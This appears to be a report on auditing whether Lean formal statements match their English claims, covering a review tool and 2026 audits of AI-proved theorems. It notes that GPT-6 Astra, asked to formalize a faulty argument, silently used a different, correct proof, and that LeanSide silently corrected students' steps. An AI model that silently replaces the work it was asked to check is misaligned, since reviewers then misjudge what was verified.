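*ProofPatch* lets a reviewer make a small change to a Lean statement, called a challenge, and see whether the changed version holds. It works on the elaborated statement, which is what the kernel receives after Lean has expanded the notation and filled in everything left implicit. The paper's main example is a function that moves a number into the interval from `lo` to `hi`:

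```
def clamp (lo hi x : ℤ) : ℤ := max lo (min hi x)

theorem clamp_le_hi (lo hi x : ℤ) (h : lo ≤ hi) :
    clamp lo hi x ≤ hi
```

According to the English version, the clamped value never exceeds `hi` if the interval is non-empty. The reviewer drops the hypothesis `h` to check whether the theorem needs it. ProofPatch tries the original proof on the new statement, then nine automatic provers, then a proof of the negation, and finally random values. The original proof no longer works, and testing random values produces a counterexample. When `lo` is 1, `hi` is 0 and `x` is 1, the clamped value is 1, which is above `hi`, so the theorem needs `h`. The English version also requires a non-empty interval, so the reviewer accepts the theorem.

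A companion theorem, `lo_le_clamp`, has the same hypothesis and concludes that `lo ≤ clamp lo hi x`. The original proof still works without `h`, because the larger of `lo` and another number is never below `lo`. The English doesn't mention a non-empty interval, so the reviewer rejects the theorem for its unnecessary hypothesis.

ProofPatch automatically runs some checks on every statement. It searches for a counterexample to the statement as written, drops each hypothesis in turn, and replaces the conclusion with `False`. If Lean can prove the version with `False`, the hypotheses contradict each other, as `n < 3` and `5 < n` do. A check typically takes 0.4 seconds.

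### Reviews that lapse

A review can go out of date even when the theorem's text stays the same. ProofPatch therefore stores each review decision with fingerprints of the English text, the elaborated statement and every project definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. If any of these changes, the decision lapses unless the kernel confirms that the old and new versions are equal by definition.

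Suppose somebody rewrites the body of `clamp` as `min hi (max lo x)`. The old and new versions give the same result on every non-empty interval, but `clamp 5 0 7` changes from 5 to 0. Every proof in the file still compiles. ProofPatch sends six of the file's seven decisions back for review, including those on two theorems that use `clamp` only through another function. It also blocks the edit, because the reviewer had locked the definition.

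According to *ProofPatch*, all six decisions still stand after the edit, but the reasons for two have changed. `clamp_le_hi` no longer needs `h`, because the smaller of `hi` and another number never exceeds `hi`, while `lo_le_clamp` now needs it. A reviewer who rejected `lo_le_clamp` for an unnecessary hypothesis would have to reconsider.

One test used 229 real edits to Mathlib and an invented review decision for each of 12,898 theorems. Of these decisions, 118 lapsed, and comparing only the text of each theorem would have missed 78 of them. But any upgrade of Lean or Mathlib cancels every decision, so a project that upgrades often would have to repeat its reviews.

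### How much the flags could add

The automatic checks ran on 1,527 statements that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful:

| What counts as a flag | Flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample or contradictory hypotheses | 47 | 0.96 | 5% |
| Also a removable hypothesis | 85 | 0.88 | 8% |

Precision is the share of flags that fell on statements labelled unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful statements that were flagged. Even with the broader definition, about 850 unfaithful statements were not flagged. Most of these were consistent and true but about the wrong thing, an error that can't be detected by a check that doesn't use the English text.

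Eight of the ten false alarms under the broader definition were redundant hypotheses in faithful statements, and the other two were false theorems that the labellers had accepted. Precision was high partly because about 60% of the statements were unfaithful. If only 5% had been unfaithful, about a fifth of the broader flags would have been correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. A counterexample that Lean has confirmed is decisive no matter how rare errors are.

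No human reviewer took part in the evaluation, so these figures measure only the flags. Kaufman and colleagues' programmers caught 49% of errors. Reviewers with that detection rate would catch about 53% if they acted on every flag, read as carefully as before, and the flags were unrelated to which errors they miss. Reviewers might catch more by choosing their own challenges, but they would first have to suspect the right part of the statement.

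### English beside the formal text

Back-translations may have helped the students in Guo and colleagues' LeanSide study, who flagged most unfaithful steps. The study had no group without back-translations, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It was probably large, because the students couldn't write Lean and most got nothing useful from reading it. Comments didn't help the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study, because they could already read the Python that the comments restated.

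Many of the comments were also inaccurate, but that can't be the whole explanation, since accurate comments didn't help either. An accurate comment on the wrong `common` postcondition would say that the result equals the sorted elements of the first list that are also in the second and occur once in the result. To find the error, the reader would still have to think of a case with a repeated element.

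The students compared each claim with a step they had just written. They often noticed that the two looked different, then used their knowledge of mathematics to decide whether the difference mattered. One student had written "Hence" twice in a step, and the back-translation showed that the system had misread what the first "Hence" referred to.

Back-translation can also hide an error. The obvious English for `n - m` is "n minus m", which leaves out that Lean's natural-number subtraction returns zero when `m` is larger than `n`. A translation for an auditor would have to state such conventions, even where that makes the prose clumsy.

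### Seeded errors and double formalization

A project can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting wrong statements among the real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors and also find 6 real errors. Their estimated detection rate is 60%, which suggests that there are about 10 real errors in all and that they missed about 4. With only 20 planted errors, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%.

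If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will overstate how well reviewers find errors. Kaufman and colleagues' experiment works like a seeded test but avoids much of this problem, because its wrong postconditions were real mistakes by models. The misformalizations that the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have fixed could supply similar material for Lean, though they include only errors that somebody found.

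In double formalization, two people or models independently translate the same English, and a prover then tries to show that the two translations are equivalent. If it finds a case where they differ, the reviewer knows where to look. The disagreement rate also gives a lower bound on the error rate. If the English is clear and two translators disagree on 10% of statements, at least one translator is wrong on 5% or more of them.

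A reviewer can learn much less from agreement between two translations than from disagreement, because both translators can make the same mistake, as happened with the paired forms in *AuXSpec*. For example, two people who both forget that ℕ includes 0 would write the same wrong statement.

Li and colleagues' recheck of ProofNetVerif comes closer to testing whether comparing formalizations helps people. Equivalence checks against a reference formalization helped pick out suspicious cases, and people then reversed 102 earlier acceptances. A second reading without those checks might have led to some of the same changes.

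## What did review of the AI-proved theorems of 2026 find?

In 2026, AI systems settled a series of well-known conjectures, and many of the results came with a Lean proof. People outside the AI companies then had to work out what Lean had checked. They have found hardly any outright misformalizations, but they haven't yet examined most of the statements. The more common problems were that the Lean theorem covered less than the paper announced, or that its meaning depended on thousands of lines of definitions that nobody was known to have read.

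### Lean code for part of a claim

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. The company said its models had spent an average of three hours on each result (mathematician Benjamin Friedman, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Kevin Buzzard, writing for Xena five weeks later, counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers. Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were incomplete when the company published.

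Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, with no restriction on dimension or characteristic. The main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers an impressive result, but it isn't the conjecture. Someone who knows only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture, and would have to open the file and match its theorem to the corollary to find out that it doesn't.

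Three papers in the release, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Buzzard has no reason to expect problems in the others, but says that for many of them nobody has systematically compared the formal statements with the papers. The AnnalsChallenge team took ten months to write and review 50 statements, and at that pace 290 would take nearly five years. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls that belief basically an appeal to authority and objects to treating a problem as solved on the day its solution appears.

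The newest case has a similar gap. According to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must have the sphere's standard smooth structure. In early December, OpenAI posted six papers that disprove it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers claim infinitely many counterexamples, but Lean accepted a proof of only one. One counterexample is still enough to refute the conjecture.

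OpenAI also gave two arguments for the counterexample, but only one has a Lean proof. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison helped to invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) jokes that without a Lean proof this argument may be nonsense, and invites people to use their AIs to help formalize it in a new repository.

Some formalizers disclose such gaps themselves. Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is that, for some constant *C*, *n* points in the plane never have more than *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n* pairs exactly one unit apart. The Lean project described in Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* refutes this for every *C*. A benchmark problem with almost the same name requires sets of points with at least *n* to the power 1 + *δ* such pairs for some fixed *δ* above zero, which is a stronger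 result because *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The project's description mentions the difference, so readers don't have to discover it from the formulas.

### Statements that existed before the proof

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize and verify it in Lean, according to an OpenAI account that Simon Willison quotes.

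OpenAI used a formal statement that was already in *Formal Conjectures* and that the project's human reviewers had approved. OpenAI changed only the statement's imports, attributes, namespace and notation, so an auditor can compare the two versions without knowing much about fluids. More importantly, nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) had recommended "challenge files", which state a theorem and leave the proof blank, partly because they establish a standard target.

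The official description of the Navier–Stokes prize problem offers four alternatives. In two of them solutions always stay smooth, and in the other two they can break down. OpenAI proved the two about breakdown, which allow an outside force. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people mean the versions without a force when they talk about "the Navier–Stokes problem", and that OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. A formal statement can therefore match the official text and still differ from what many readers think was proved.

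Statements already in *Formal Conjectures* have helped confirm other results too. The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant must be reversible. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, and a formal proof then confirmed it against the statement in the collection. Mathematicians could also check this result by hand because, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* explains, the function fits in a single social media post. Its Jacobian determinant is always −2, yet it sends several different points to the same place. An existing statement also helped confirm the solution of the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure.

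A statement written in advance can still be wrong. When Boris Alexeev used the prover Aristotle on Erdős Problem 124, the statement in *Formal Conjectures* contained an unintended extra hypothesis. A proof that relied on it would have left part of the problem unsolved, but Aristotle's didn't use it, so the same argument proves the theorem without it. The mistake was harmless, but nobody could have known that without looking at the proof, or deleting the hypothesis and checking that the proof still worked.

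Mathlib contains formal statements of a few famous problems. It has included a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis for several years, so anyone auditing a formal proof of the hypothesis can start by checking that the final theorem uses that definition instead of a new one with a similar name.

### A faithful statement with a different proof

Bastounis and colleagues raised a different objection to the Navier–Stokes work. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but argue that it doesn't show the written proof is correct, because the Lean proof uses another argument. OpenAI describes the repository's contents as formalizations of the results in the papers, which a reader could take as support for the written proof too.

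Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school-level example. Let *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, and suppose a student wants to prove that *p*(*x*) is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The student factors it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1, while *p*(0) = 1. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which does prove the claim. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the faulty argument into Lean, it used the correct factorization and returned a proof that compiled. That proof shows that the theorem is true, but it is not evidence that the student's reasoning was valid. LeanSide also silently corrected students' proof steps in this way.

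Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One is the lemma with an extra derivative. The other is a bound on the effect of pressure, used to help show that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds this effect using only the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The closest Lean theorem also uses the size of that difference's gradient, or how rapidly the difference changes from place to place. Neither bound is a weaker form of the other, and the reviewers find the two hard to compare.

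The derivations also differ. The paper cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses only a simpler property of that operation, but has to introduce the gradient to apply it. A formalizer might well prefer this route because it requires less outside theory. The Lean proof still shows that the two solutions are the same, so the change doesn't weaken the final theorem.

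Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they want it to go through normal peer review. After a preliminary look, they predict substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations. They call the manual checking "delicate and highly time consuming".

They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). This worst-case result rules out a program that translates every possible text faithfully, but an auditor can't use it to predict whether a particular lemma will be hard to translate.

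The mismatches matter if a mathematician wants to reuse the pressure bound in another paper, because Lean never checked the printed version. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can audit the Lean statement and rely on its proof.

### Objections to the August results

The most direct challenge to an AI-proved theorem concerns Connes's rigidity conjecture, the subject of one of ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August. Every countable group has an associated algebra of operators, called its group von Neumann algebra. Connes conjectured that for groups with two properties, ICC and property (T), this algebra determines the group. OpenAI's model produced an infinite family of different groups that have both properties and the same algebra.

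Nielsen calls this disproof invalid in a paper whose abstract theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon on 13 September. According to the abstract, Nielsen followed the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, found two independent ways it fails, and formalized both in Lean without errors or gaps. Nielsen concludes that the conjecture "remains open".

So each side has Lean code that compiles. If Nielsen's theorems contradicted OpenAI's and used the same definitions, together they would prove a contradiction, and Lean would be unsound. It is far more likely that one side's formal definitions don't match the accompanying text. A person has to compare both sets of definitions with the standard ones to find out which side that is, because compiling the files again can't show it.

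The other evidence supports OpenAI's result. With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, independently constructed two different groups with the required properties and the same algebra. In OpenAI's basic pair, one group has an element of order four and the other doesn't, whereas Zhou builds both groups from the same two components, combined in different ways. A fault in OpenAI's groups would therefore not affect Zhou's counterexample, and Connes's conjecture is false either way. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as having the claimed properties, and the reference site MathWorld credits them with the disproof.

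The two constructions aren't fully independent, because they use the same general principle, and an error in it would affect both. Zhou used Lean for only selected parts of the argument and checked the rest by hand. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, also lists a conditional formalization of Zhou's counterexample, one that assumes some of the results it needs.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) collects 18 assessments of the ten August results. None found an error in a main result that further checking confirmed. The assessments vary in depth, and some mainly address the written proofs rather than the formal statements. The only assessment of the Connes result found the main construction sound and raised mostly issues of notation and exposition. One of the two reviewers of a result about volumes of convex bodies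 asked for a major revision because the analysis was too compressed to verify.

One of the objections was a false alarm. It involved a result in quantum information theory about games that players repeat many times in parallel. The proof has a condition on the average probability of losing a round, and the typeset paper marks the loss with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about winning, and an early audit reported an error. The objection was mathematically plausible for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it only after looking at the original page. Anyone comparing a Lean statement with text extracted from a PDF could make the same mistake.

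Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of the parallel-repetition theorem in 2016, wrote *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* before reading OpenAI's proof. In it, he presumes that the proof is correct and mentions that there is supposedly a Lean formalization. This was a quick reaction, not a review, but it suggests how a Lean proof can reassure even a specialist who hasn't yet seen what it states.

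### Thirteen million lines of proof

Fermat's Last Theorem has a short statement, but the Lean proof that Anthropic announced on 4 September runs to 13 million lines. Anthropic's AI system generated it in 11 days, whereas the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. Buzzard tried to compile it in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in principle delete files, but the computer ran out of memory. Buzzard refused to make any claim about the proof until it compiled, so Anthropic gave Buzzard temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

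Buzzard then asked an AI agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. Such lines can, for example, introduce notation that changes how Lean interprets a later statement. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agent found roughly 100 lines, which Buzzard read. They defined a convenience command for writing proofs. Buzzard concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely and that the code plainly developed the mathematics the proof needs. The agent's list spared him from reading all 13 million lines and made the check quick, but he relied on the agent to find every relevant line.

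Checking that a formal statement is faithful does not expose bugs in the proof checker. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited an error in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. According to an account by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it three days after Kumar's release. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

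Hales considers whether Lean's logical foundations are reliable. Lean uses type theory, while most mathematicians learn set theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showing that standard set theory can be encoded in a type theory like Lean's, and that a version of that type theory can be encoded in set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. These results give some reassurance about the rules Lean is supposed to follow, but the Collatz bug was in the program that applies them.

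### Statements that depend on thousands of lines

The classification of finite simple groups says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of it. The theorem itself takes only a few lines, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines are crucial to the theorem's meaning, including definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet have. Cârstea considered even a quarter of those 5,600 lines too much to check in a reasonable time.

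Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof by Axiom's system by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

This is good evidence against some errors but not others. If the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a definition were so broad that it matched extra groups, the list would still include every finite simple group, so the theorem would remain true and might be easier to prove. A proof that every group on the list is simple would catch some of these errors. An extremely broad definition would probably have led to a suspiciously short proof.

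A statement without a proof lacks even this support. When Buzzard wrote in November, someone had submitted a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture to *Formal Conjectures* that relied on more than 10,000 lines of code that weren't in Mathlib. The conjecture is about which features of a geometric space come from smaller spaces defined by polynomial equations. To state it, the contributor had to define the cycle class map, which links those smaller spaces to the features. Test lemmas could check parts of this definition, but reviewers would still have to decide whether the lemmas covered enough.

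Projects can reuse existing definitions instead of writing them again. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) builds on several OpenAI results. Mghirbi formalized its main theorem with AI coding agents, which were not allowed to change the file of definitions and statements. Several definitions in that file came almost word for word from OpenAI's public code. According to the paper, readers must still trust that the definitions mean what they are supposed to mean. Reuse gives more people a reason to read the definitions, but a mistake in one would now affect both projects.

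Moving such definitions into Mathlib would subject them to human review. Mathlib already has about 3,000 open pull requests, more than 600 of them active in the review queue, according to The Next Web. Mathlib doesn't currently accept reviews by AI, and its reviewers are reluctant to review AI-written code because most of the AI submissions they receive are poor.
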